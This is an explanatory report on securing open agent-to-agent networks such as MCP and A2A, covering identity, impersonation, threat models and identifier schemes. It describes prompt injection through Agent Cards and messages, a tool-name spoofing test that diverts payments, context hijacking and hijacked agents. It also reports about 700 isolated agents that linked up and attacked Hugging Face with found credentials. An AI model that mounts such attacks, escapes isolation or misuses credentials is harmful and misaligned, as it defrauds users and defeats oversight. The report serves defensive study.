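# Agentic web interfaces: securing open agent-to-agent networks against impersonation and abuse

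## What the agentic web is and how two unknown agents deal with each other

The agentic web is a web on which AI agents find, instruct and pay one another and use websites on behalf of people. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal and works towards it by reading pages, calling other programs, filling in forms and sometimes spending money. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines the agentic web as a distributed ecosystem in which agents plan, coordinate and carry out tasks as intermediaries, alongside the ordinary traffic between people and pages. People remain the end users, but agents do the navigating for them.

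Yang and colleagues illustrate the change with a flight booking. On the traditional web, a traveller visits several travel sites, sets filters, compares fares across tabs and books a flight. On the agentic web, the traveller tells an agent to book a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent does the rest, coordinating with other agents if it needs to. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

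Much of this is fairly safe as long as the agent deals only with services that its maker chose and vetted. An open network has no such restriction, so the traveller's agent may come across a seller that neither the traveller nor the agent's maker has heard of. It then has to decide within seconds whether to hand over a passport number and a payment, without a human looking at the website.

### Interfaces for agents

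Most web agents today use interfaces built for human users or developers. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop training agents to cope with these interfaces and design a new kind.

Lù and colleagues first criticize how agents perceive web pages. Some agents receive a screenshot, which omits anything the page currently hides, such as the entries in a closed menu. Others receive the page's underlying tree of elements, which contains nearly everything, including a lot of markup used only to display the page. The tree can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and companies bill by. Lù and colleagues estimate that a single 20-step task could cost roughly $40 with GPT-4.1. They assume that the model reads a full million tokens at every step, at $2 per million, so the estimate is for a bad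 case rather than a typical one.

An agent can also bypass the page and use a site's application programming interface (API), a set of commands for other programs. APIs usually offer fewer actions than the page does. They rarely support something as simple as re-sorting the list a shopper is looking at, and operators reject requests from programs that call too often. APIs can also weaken security, because an agent with a powerful key to a site's internal API can skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page.

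Agents also burden website owners by repeatedly loading heavy pages. Owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, but these get harder for people as agents get better at solving them. Sites can also use the older robots.txt file to list what automated visitors should leave alone, but it does not distinguish a bulk crawler from an agent that a disabled person relies on to use the web.

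Lù and colleagues propose an Agentic Web Interface (AWI), a website interface designed for agents, and give six principles for it:

- It should be standardised, with a defined structure and set of actions.
- It should be human-centric, so that a person can pause an agent midway and change the task.
- It should be safe against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic failures.
- It should represent pages optimally, with what the agent needs for the task and nothing else.
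- It should be efficient to host, because agent traffic will grow.
- It should be friendly to the developers who will have to install and maintain it.

Some of their suggestions would make sites more efficient and convenient to use. Sites could share higher-level actions, so that one command replaces a sequence of clicks and keystrokes. A translation tool could keep the agent's and the human's views of a site in sync. Sites could also send small versions of their images first, since a gallery meant for people might exceed 100 megabytes.

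Two other suggestions concern security. The first is an access control list specifically for agents, which sets out what each one may read or do. An airline's site could use it to let the traveller's agent search for and reserve flights, hide the credit card number from the agent (a password manager would fill it in), and require the traveller to confirm anything destructive, such as deleting an account. The second is a task queue. The site caps the number of agents it serves at once and makes the rest wait for a free slot, which keeps it responsive for people and offers some protection against flooding.

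In this position paper, Lù and colleagues offer no prototype because they think the design should come out of a collective effort. The paper therefore does not show how much an AWI would save or which attacks it would stop. It also leaves open how a site would tell which agent has arrived and for whom it acts, which the site must know to apply an access list for agents. Lù and colleagues suggest that a site ask for a passkey or a fingerprint to distinguish the user from the agent, but this would not distinguish one agent from another.

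### MCP and A2A

Lù and colleagues argue that an AWI is an interface, not a protocol. A protocol sets how messages are formatted and sent, while an interface sets what a visitor can do at the other end. They contrast AWIs with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server sends the application a list of its tools, each with a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, the application calls it, and the server returns the result.

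Each MCP server's developer chooses its tools and their inputs, so two servers can both follow the protocol and still differ. Lù and colleagues give the example of the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab, where a function that fetches a file might need an owner and a repository name on one and a project number on the other. An AWI would work the same way on every site.

Their other contrast, over state, holds up less well today. They described MCP as stateless, meaning that each request stands alone, so an agent that wants a list of shoes sorted by price must request the whole list again. But MCP had sessions at the time. The maintainers removed them in the release of 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server that needs continuity now issues an explicit handle, a label for the list or basket in question, and the model passes it back with the next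 call. An MCP server can therefore offer "sort this list" if its developer builds that in. MCP does not guarantee that every server will offer it, so that part of the argument for AWIs still holds.

The same release tightened the rules for logging in, where the maintainers say developers spend most of their integration time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, though downloads are a loose measure of how many agents use MCP.

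Agent2Agent (A2A) handles communication between independent agents, while MCP connects AI applications to tools or data (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both. For example, an airline-booking agent might receive a task over A2A and then look up fares in a database over MCP.

Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* describes four core objects in A2A. The Agent Card is a machine-readable file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A task is the unit of work, with its own number and a state such as "working" or "completed". The agents exchange messages during the task, and an artifact is what the task produces. The protocol assumes that agents are opaque to each other. Each can see the other's card and the progress of the task, but not the other's model, memory, tools or plan. Competing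 companies can accept these terms. For security, they mean that neither agent can inspect the other and both must rely on outside evidence.

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was frozen on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol and companies already run it in production. Huawei uses it between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants the same way, with a double authorisation for each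 request. Because these partnerships are between companies that know each other, they show that A2A works for connecting agents but provide little evidence of how well it works between strangers.

Old and new versions will also coexist for some time. Version 1.0 changed the message format enough to break every program written for version 0.3, and Ghumare's sample card lists each address twice, once for each version.

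### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Nearly every defence in this field rests on a few older ideas from computer security.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, a short value that depends on both the key and the exact text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one character changes. A valid signature therefore proves that a holder of the private key signed this exact message, but not who that holder is or that the message is true.

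Website certificates fill part of the gap. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browsers and other programs accept, signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. The website proves during the connection that it holds the matching private key. The padlock in a browser is based on this check and means that the connection leads to the domain in the address bar. But a fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from an airline's can get a valid certificate for it.

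An access token is a short piece of data that lets its holder perform specific actions for a set time, much as a hotel key card opens one room until checkout. The traveller might log in to the airline and have it issue a token that lets an agent book flights without seeing the password. Keys, certificates and tokens are all credentials, which are data an agent uses to prove a claim about itself. Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

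Identification, authentication and authorisation are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. Identifying an agent means establishing which agent it is supposed to be, such as a particular traveller's assistant. Authenticating it means checking the proof of that claim, and authorising it means deciding what it may do once the proof holds. An airline might authenticate the traveller's agent with certainty and still refuse to let it spend the traveller's frequent-flyer miles. An impostor gets in by defeating authentication, but giving an agent far more permission than its task needs is a failure of authorisation, which better keys will not fix.

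Prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its principal's, has no close equivalent among these older ideas. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in a web page, a product description or another agent's reply can act as a command. Signatures do not help much, because a correctly signed message from a correctly identified sender can also carry injected text.

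### Buying a ticket from an unknown agent

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a ticket from San Francisco to New York next weekend, for $400 at most. The assistant is the client agent, which looks for another agent and gives it a task. The provider agent offers the service and carries out the task. Here, it is an airline-booking agent that the client has never dealt with. A2A Project's *What is A2A* describes a larger trip, with separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency, but booking one flight raises all the main questions of trust. The purchase takes six steps under the rules in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

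The client agent has to find a seller. A provider can publish its Agent Card at a fixed path on its own domain, where a client that knows the domain name can find it. A client without a domain name searches a directory, a service that lists agents and returns those that match a query. A2A permits directories but does not define one. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the second part of the builder's guide, lists the lack of a standard registry among the protocol's gaps, and few agents have public cards so far. The traveller now depends on whoever runs the directory, and may not know whether anyone checked that an entry under an airline's name belongs to that airline, or why one seller ranks above the others.

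Next the client reads the card, which names the company behind the agent, describes the agent's skills with sample requests, and lists the addresses at which it accepts tasks and the login methods it supports. A2A doesn't require the company to sign the card, but the specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust it. Signer and verifier both first put the card into a canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, because otherwise two cards with the same content could yield different signatures. A card may also include the web address of the key that verifies it. If the client fetches the key from there without further checks, a swindler's card will pass verification as easily as an airline's. Ghumare notes that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to deal with the organisation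 behind the key. The card's only evidence that the agent is good at booking flights is the seller's own description. The descriptions also go into the client's language model, so they can be used for prompt injection before the two agents have exchanged any messages.

Then the client logs in. It picks one of the login methods on the card, obtains a credential and attaches it to every request. The provider must authenticate each request and then apply its own policy on what this client may do. The specification requires an encrypted connection in production but only recommends that the client verify the provider's identity by checking its certificate. It also has the client obtain its credential "out of band", meaning outside A2A. Inside a company, or between two firms with a contract, an administrator arranges this. Between strangers, it is much less clear who would issue the credential and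 why the other side should accept it. The specification treats agents as "standard enterprise applications", an assumption that fits an open network less well. Even after a sound login has established which agent is calling, the provider still needs evidence that the traveller sent that agent to buy a ticket.

After logging in, the client sends the task. In the specification's example, a client asks for a flight, and the provider opens a task, marks it as needing input and asks for the departure city and destination. The client replies under the same task number that the trip is from San Francisco to New York. On both sides, each message is text from a stranger that ends up in a language model. The client also has to judge how much to disclose. The provider may need a date of birth and a passport number to issue a ticket, but hardly needs them to quote a fare. The provider may also pass part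 of the work to other agents, which opacity hides from the client, so the client cannot see where the data goes next. Passing on authority in this way is called delegation, and the traveller has so far approved only the first step.

A2A itself does not move money. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which adds a layer for authorising payments, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. In A2A, a provider that needs an approval or a credential in the middle of a task can set the task's state to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The client can supply it, refuse, or put the request to the traveller. If the client is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The specification advises sending the credential directly to the agent that asked, because every agent in between could otherwise read it. The change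 of state does not itself grant authorisation, as Ghumare stresses, and an approval for one interruption must not carry over to later messages in the same task. At this point the provider needs proof that the traveller agreed to pay this amount, for this flight, to this payee, and the traveller needs assurance that the provider cannot charge more.

Finally, the provider returns the ticket as an artifact. If the booking takes a while, the client can keep a connection open, poll for the status, or give the provider an address to notify. If it gives an address, it must check the credentials on each notification, or anybody who learned the address could report a purchase that never happened. Only the provider marks the task as completed, and A2A does not check whether a seat exists. A careful client would look up the booking reference with the airline that operates the flight, using contact details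 it did not get from the seller. If the reference is worthless, the traveller will want to know who ran the agent and whether anyone can stop it from selling more tickets. The answer depends on what both sides recorded, and the specification only recommends that agents keep audit trails for sensitive operations.

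## Identify who could impersonate whom and what abuse could follow

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do and what the defenders assume. Defenders should write it before they choose defences, because a control that stops one attacker can be useless against another. For example, signing an Agent Card stops tampering but does not stop a dishonest seller.

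### Writing the threat model

For the flight booking, a defender would first list the parties: the traveller, the client agent, the directory, the provider agent, the airline and any agents the provider passes work to. The defender would then note what each could lose. The traveller could lose $400 and a passport number, and the airline could lose seats or frequent-flyer miles. Finally, the defender would write down who might impersonate each party and what that party could do wrong under its own name.

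The model also needs checkable goals. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents from different organisations, has four. Every request should come from a known agent, every action should be allowed, every agent should run its approved setup, and someone should be able to trace every action afterwards. For the booking, this means the airline can name the agent behind each reservation, no agent spends more than $400, the booking agent still runs the model and instructions its owner approved, and someone can trace a worthless ticket to its seller. The architecture does not cover encryption between organisations or keeping services running under load. Such exclusions are normal, but someone else then has to deal with any flood of requests that takes the booking agent offline.

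Published threat models assume very different attackers. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who logs in properly and sends only messages that A2A permits, whether as a client, a provider or a go-between in both roles. They also assume that everyone follows all the specification's recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. With help from a language model, they turned the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for permitted sequences of messages that break one of A2A's own security goals. They report 11 such flaws. A company cannot remove these by implementing A2A more carefully, because the specification allows them.

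The attacker in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) is similar but weaker. It runs one agent with genuine credentials and ordinary privileges, and it cannot steal keys, collude with others or tamper with the software supply chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also considers stolen certificates and colluding agents. Someone who steals a key could still compromise a network that withstands the *Agent-Canary-Mas* attacker, so a claim that a network is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker it assumes.

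### Five kinds of impersonation

An agent has several identities, and an attacker may need to fake only one. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, distinguishes five: the code, the running copy of it, the context that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the subject the agent acts for. In the flight booking, the assistant holds the credential and the traveller is the subject.

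A false provider is a swindler's agent that poses as the airline's. In *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025) describe how the swindler can forge the answer to a client's search, or register a look-alike agent and wait for clients to choose it. Either way, the swindler gets the traveller's money and passport number. Ferrag and colleagues suggest signed search results and lists of approved agents, but an approved list also shuts out honest sellers that nobody has vetted yet. *InterSAGE* (2026) traces the problem to self-declared names and API keys, which don't tie an agent to its developer, code or operator.

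A false client deceives the airline. An attacker who has stolen the assistant's access token can cancel the traveller's flight or book another, and one who has only recorded a valid request may be able to resend it and buy a second ticket.

With a false principal, the agent may be the one it claims to be, but the traveller never sent it. For example, a genuine assistant could ask to spend the miles of someone who has never used it. Delegation makes such claims harder to check because, as Lotfi and colleagues found, A2A establishes identity separately for each connection and does not carry it along the chain. Agents further down cannot verify who started the request, so a dishonest go-between can collect credentials meant for others. An owner can also falsely deny responsibility for an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes the case of an owner who disclaims what an agent did, as a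 company might after its agent sells a worthless ticket.

An agent can also pass as a human, often without any malice. Once the traveller gives the assistant an airline password, the airline's records show the traveller doing whatever the assistant does. The OpenID Foundation considers this sharing of credentials the most pressing threat to agent systems today. Its members report private equity firms whose assistants read email under partners' logins, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports are anecdotal and give no figures, but they show why investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program acted. Malicious agents can also pass as humans deliberately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site cannot force agents to declare themselves. An airline could build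 an AWI with careful access rules and still find undeclared agents on the page it built for people.

Finally, someone can take over a genuine agent. If an attacker gets into the airline's booking agent and replaces its model or rewrites its instructions, the agent keeps its real name, address and key, and passes every check on them. This is why *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* requires that other organisations be able to check which model and prompt the agent is actually running. Prompt injection can have the same result, but the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads. The owner of a hijacked agent has to revoke its keys and rebuild it, but this would not help an agent that keeps reading hostile text.

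### Abuse under a true name

Even perfect identity checks would still allow a lot of abuse. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes an identity and discovery layer for agents and lists what it leaves to other controls, including prompt injection, leaks inside a business's own processes and false claims about what an agent can do.

Injected instructions are included here because a correctly identified agent can send them. Flooding is an old abuse, but in a newer version the targeted agent generates the load itself. The OpenID Foundation describes inputs that trap an agent in a loop of planning and calling tools, which ties up the service and runs up the agent owner's bill.

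An agent can commit fraud just by lying about what it offers. Lotfi and colleagues show that an agent can follow every A2A rule and still advertise skills it lacks, receive confidential data with the task and return a fabricated result. None of this triggers a protocol error. In the flight booking, the agent could return a ticket for a seat that does not exist.

A fellow customer could also steal data. A2A groups related tasks under a shared context, and Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification does not tie a context to the client that opened it. Another authenticated client of the same booking agent could therefore add tasks to the traveller's context and read the data accumulated there, which might include an itinerary and passport details.

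*Who is the 'I' in AI?* uses "spoofing" to mean both presenting someone else's credentials and running a swarm of identities that are each valid. This section treats the swarm, known as a Sybil attack, as abuse, because checking any one identity would reveal nothing wrong. Better authentication stops the use of someone else's credentials, but Sybil attacks call for limits on how many identities one party can have.

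### When no single operator controls all the parties

Who can act on these threats depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, an airline that runs its own search, pricing and booking agents can inspect them, test them together and shut them down. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a marketplace sets. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national systems but is routine because both follow a shared international framework. An open environment has no common rules. A traveller's assistant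 that deals with an unknown seller is in an open environment, even if every other agent on the trip works under contract.

Crossing an organisational boundary weakens four practices that a single operator can take for granted:

- Attribution, meaning working out who caused what. Each company logs its own side, and the records do not join up unless both use the same identifiers.
- Authorisation. A company cannot take back a commitment or data once the other side has it.
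- Oversight. No participant sees the whole pattern of behaviour, so each may find only its own share of a larger failure.
- Evaluation. A company cannot put another firm's agent in its own test environment, and has to make do with joint tests or guesses about how that agent behaves.

Reid and colleagues illustrate authorisation with a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. The limit should have been $10,000, and the company corrects it during a negotiation lasting several days. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong and no one impersonated anybody. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which may not exist in an open environment.

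Open environments also have no authority that can issue identities to all agents, so an agent that cheats can return under another name. According to Reid and colleagues, technical standards for agent credentials exist, but a widely trusted issuer does not. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, filled for websites. They advise organisations to treat every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile until a similar issuer exists. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or give it more freedom and have it join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, which are still immature.

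The framework suits the airline better than the traveller, because it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents and does not analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design, and those with public-facing agents tightly restricted them. Much of what Reid and colleagues write about the open tier is therefore reasoning about what could go wrong, with little experience to check it against.

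### How four protocols compare

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate message formats and record them in shared documents for others to reuse. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner can use a key to prove control of it without a central registry.

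The analysis follows the risk assessment guide of NIST, the US standards agency, and identifies 12 weaknesses, four in each of three phases: creation, operation and update. For each weakness, each protocol gets a score from 1 to 3 for how likely an attacker is to exploit it and another for how much damage would follow. The product of the two scores gives the risk level, where 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. An unlikely catastrophe therefore rates only medium, which matters to anyone who worries mainly about rare, severe attacks.

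| Protocol | Creation | Operation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Among the riskiest: components can join without strict identity checks | High: nothing ties a tool to its provider | High: no forced revocation and no required signatures on updates |
| A2A | Middle: login tokens limit misuse, but nothing keeps names unique | Moderate: tokens can last too long | Old privileges and versions can persist, but damage tends to stay local |
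| Agora | Among the riskiest: agents declare their own identities | High: altered documents can spread through negotiation | High: outdated or fake documents can spread |
| ANP | Low to medium: keys back identities | Mixed: strong login, but a successful attack can reach several layers | Lower than the rest, though organisations update at different times |

No protocol is rated low risk in every category. The differences mostly follow from how each protocol handles identity, which supports dealing with identity first. The comparison is less useful for deciding which phase to secure first, because Anbiaee and colleagues call creation the most impactful phase and update the most crucial.

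Some of the ratings also need care. The analysis predates the tighter login rules in MCP's July 2026 release, and it treats A2A's cards as unsigned, although version 1.0 supports signatures without requiring them. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tested five protocols against a set of security principles, found that A2A leaves the scope of delegation, consent, audit and revocation unspecified. These gaps matter in the traveller's case, and a "moderate" rating can hide them. *AgentRFC* also appears to contradict the table by treating a protocol called ANP as its extreme case of underspecification, but it expands the initials as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", so the two may be rating different protocols.

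Anbiaee and colleagues tested one MCP weakness by connecting a client to two servers, one for a bank-approved payment service and one belonging to an attacker, each offering a payment tool with the same name. When the client took the first match, the attacker's tool ran in none of 100 trials if the legitimate server came first and in all 100 if the attacker's did. When the client chose by description, the attacker's tool again ran in either none or all of the trials, depending on which server's description contained the reassuring details. When the attacker copied the description exactly and the client broke ties at random, the attacker's tool ran 52 times.

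Those 52 are about what a coin toss would give, and the zeros and hundreds follow from the selection rules. The experiment shows that a client can send a payment request to the wrong provider even if no encryption is broken and no machine is hacked. It does not estimate how often real clients do so, partly because the attacker's server is already visible to the client when the experiment starts.

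Every taxonomy here has the same limit. It can show that an attack is possible and which control is missing, but not how many attackers try it or how many succeed. Anbiaee and colleagues say that their ratings rest on design documents and judgement rather than incidents, because the protocols had few public deployments. Better data will be slow to arrive because, as Reid and colleagues note, public databases record mainly failures that have already become public, and companies tend to keep the rest private to protect their reputations.

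Laboratory success rates do not fill the gap. Ferrag and colleagues collect figures from about 50% to 100% for attacks on language models and agents, but these come from separate studies with different targets, some dating from 2023, and count only the attempts that researchers chose to make. *Agent-Canary-Mas* has a more useful design because it changes one property at a time and separates attacks that only trigger an event in the protocol from those that go on to expose data, obtain an approval or change the outcome. This would distinguish a strange message that only reached the traveller's assistant from one that also cost the traveller money.

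### Research agendas as tests

Ferrag and colleagues proposed research on authentication, integrity verification and real-time anomaly detection for AWIs. They also proposed formal verification (mathematical proof that a protocol has a given property), sandboxes for testing agents, and transparent auditing of agents' actions.

Later research agendas also cover identity but put more weight on what happens after login. The OpenID Foundation wants research on identity across organisations, on managing and revoking credentials, and on replacing long-lived secrets. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) adds tracing of where data and instructions came from, coordinated responses to attacks, and evaluation against attackers who adapt. Anbiaee and colleagues want protections for agents that combine several protocols, where an attacker might relay a message from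 one protocol into another.

The agendas also suggest that authentication should come before anomaly detection. The OpenID Foundation argues that anomaly detection assumes each credential belongs to one actor with consistent habits, and an agent using someone else's login breaks that assumption. The anomaly detection in Ferrag and colleagues' agenda therefore depends on the authentication in the same agenda.

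Ferrag and colleagues set no pass mark for any of their directions, and "robust authentication" can neither succeed nor fail without one. Each direction could have a test like these:

| Direction | Who proposes it | Evidence that would meet the test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Ferrag and colleagues, OpenID Foundation, Deng and colleagues | A site identifies an agent it has never met, and that agent's principal, without manual setup, and rejects a copied credential |
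| Integrity verification | Ferrag and colleagues | After someone alters an approved interface, card, model or prompt, the other side notices before it next sends money or data |
| Anomaly detection | Ferrag and colleagues | Against attackers who know the detector, it stops a share of attacks fixed in advance, with few enough false alarms for a busy site |
| Formal verification | Ferrag and colleagues | No permitted sequence of messages lets a logged-in attacker break a stated security goal |
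| Revocation | OpenID Foundation | Every organisation refuses a cancelled credential within a stated time |
| Tracing | Deng and colleagues | Investigators follow a bad booking through several companies to a responsible person, using records alone |
| Protection across protocols | Anbiaee and colleagues | A message or credential captured in one protocol fails in another |

Lù and colleagues offered no AWI to test, but two of the tests already have provisional results for the protocols in use. A2A 1.0 fails the formal verification test because Lotfi and colleagues found 11 flaws in it. They have reported the two most severe, the unprotected contexts and the loss of identity along a chain, and are working with A2A's steering committee on changes to the specification. The test for authentication between strangers also fails for now, because Reid and colleagues found no issuer whose credentials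 most agents would accept.

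## Give each agent an identity that others can check

Most agents still have no identity of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them use credentials made for people. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. NIST's post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) points out that a key does not prove who is calling, because anyone who finds it can use it. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

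Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation during cybersecurity tests. The agents opened a channel to one another, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They had found working credentials for the site and shared what they knew about getting in.

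A verifiable identity needs a name that belongs to one party and a way for that party to prove it controls the name. The proof is usually a signature made with a private key that the agent never shares. Deciding what the name should refer to is harder.

### What the name refers to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four types of non-human identity. Model identity covers a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and where they came from. Agent identity covers one configuration of a model, with its instructions, tools and credentials. Workload identity covers a single running process. Delegated identity covers the authority that an agent holds from a person or organisation. A site also needs to know the agent's operator, which is the company that runs it and can switch it off.

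The traveller's assistant has all of these at once. It uses a commercial model, runs a particular version of the assistant software, exists as one process among thousands, belongs to the company that sells it and acts for the traveller. An impostor can get past anyone who mixes these up:

- Model. The client agent trusts a seller because it runs the same model as the airline's booking agent. A swindler can rent that model too.
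- Software version. The client confirms that the seller runs an unmodified copy of a well-known booking program. The swindler has installed the same program and connected it to a different bank account.
- Running instance. The airline confirms that its booking agent is running on the right machine under the right account. An attacker has rewritten the agent's instructions.
- Operator. The airline confirms that a request comes from the assistant's maker and concludes that the traveller sent it. Another customer of the same company is trying to spend the traveller's miles.
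- Principal. The airline receives the traveller's correct password and assumes that the traveller is present. Any agent with the password would get in.

All five checks succeed. The mistake each time is to draw a conclusion about something that nobody checked.

### Six kinds of identifier

A seller can start with its existing domain name. Before issuing a website certificate, a certificate authority asks the applicant to show control of the domain, typically by placing a particular file or record there. The client agent can use the certificate to check which domain it has reached, but not which of the airline's agents answered, unless the airline gives each one its own subdomain or key. An ordinary web connection authenticates only the server, so the airline needs another way to identify the client agent. The assistant's maker could sign requests with a key that it publishes on its own domain.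 This would identify the operator but not the principal, because few travellers have a domain where they could publish their own keys.

The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which need no registrar. In the design that *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes, the agent generates a key pair and derives its identifier from the public key. It then publishes a DID document, which lists its public keys and the addresses where others can reach it. To check the agent, a site looks up the document, sends a fresh message and verifies the agent's signature on it. The paper argues that central registration suits agents poorly, because owners can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar.

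This check proves control of a key, but it doesn't show the traveller's assistant that the DID belongs to an airline. An issuer can supply that evidence with a verifiable credential, a signed claim about the holder of a DID. For example, an aviation regulator could certify that a particular DID belongs to a licensed airline. But then the assistant has to trust the regulator's key, so the scheme again depends on a central authority.

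One option for storing DID documents is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single one can change an entry unnoticed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* puts identifiers, public keys and hashes on the chain and keeps the full documents elsewhere. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, also combines an entry on the chain with a file that describes the agent. A blockchain entry shows when someone registered an agent and which key controls it now, but it does not stop a swindler from registering an agent under the airline's name.

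Companies that run many programs mostly need to know which process is calling. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for this. When the booking agent starts, it requests a credential from an identity service. The service inspects the process from outside, checking, for example, the machine and user account it runs under, and compares the result with an administrator's rules. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token and renews it for as long as the process runs. The agent therefore needs no long-lived secret that a thief could copy from a file. Otsuka and colleagues note that SPIFFE identifies the container but does not guarantee what the process inside will do next. It also works only where the other side trusts the company's identity service. Two companies can arrange this by exchanging root keys, but companies with no prior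 relationship will not have done so.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so an owner can publish the hash and let an auditor confirm that the weights are the ones the auditor tested. A remote client cannot see the weights, so a dishonest provider can quote the hash of an approved model while running another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* criticises an earlier scheme for treating the hash as inert metadata, but concedes that nobody can recheck the hash registered under its own scheme once the agent is running, because owners keep their weights secret.

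The paper falls back on monitoring behaviour. In its example, a trading agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The platform tolerates three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a rise to 280 sets off an alarm and a rise to 230 does not. A slow network could cause a false alarm, and a careful attacker could stay under the limit. The paper's proof that this method detects a swapped model assumes that the swap changes some monitored behaviour by more than the tolerance. That may be true of a clumsy substitution, but it is much less likely for a model that behaves normally until it handles a valuable booking.

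Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence of what is running. Some processors have a protected area and a private key that the manufacturer can vouch for. When software loads into the area, the processor computes a hash of the software. The client sends a random number, and the processor signs the hash and the number together, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of an approved version. If the processor measured the model and the instructions along with the program, a change to any of them will change the hash.

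Attestation also has practical limits. The client must know the approved hash in advance and update it with every release. Many agents call a model that another company hosts, and attesting the agent's own machine does not cover that model. Text that arrives after loading, including a prompt injection, does not change the hash, so attestation cannot detect it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* excludes trusted hardware so that its design will work on any machine. This is a reasonable choice for an open network, but it gives up the best available evidence that a model has not been swapped.

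| Identifier | Who vouches | Cost | Use between organisations | Privacy | After a key theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and certificate | Certificate authority, for control of the domain only | Low | Works between strangers | Certificates are public, though the domain's owner may not be | The owner gets a new certificate under the same name, unless the thief also took the domain |
| DID | Nobody, until an issuer adds a credential | Low, plus any issuer's fee | Both sides must support the same type of DID and trust the issuer | Good if the agent uses a different DID for each site | Some types let the owner replace the key, while others require a new name |
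| SPIFFE | The company that runs the agent | Running an identity service | Companies must first exchange root keys | Names can reveal a company's internal systems | The credential soon expires and the service issues another |
| Blockchain entry | The ledger's rules, for control of the entry only | A fee for each registration or change | Anyone can read it | Poor, because the history is public and permanent | The thief may take over the entry, unless the registry has a recovery rule |
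| Model hash | The owner or an auditor | Low, but audits are expensive | Anyone can compare hashes, but few can inspect the model | Shows which model the owner declared, but not its weights | Not applicable, because a hash has no key |
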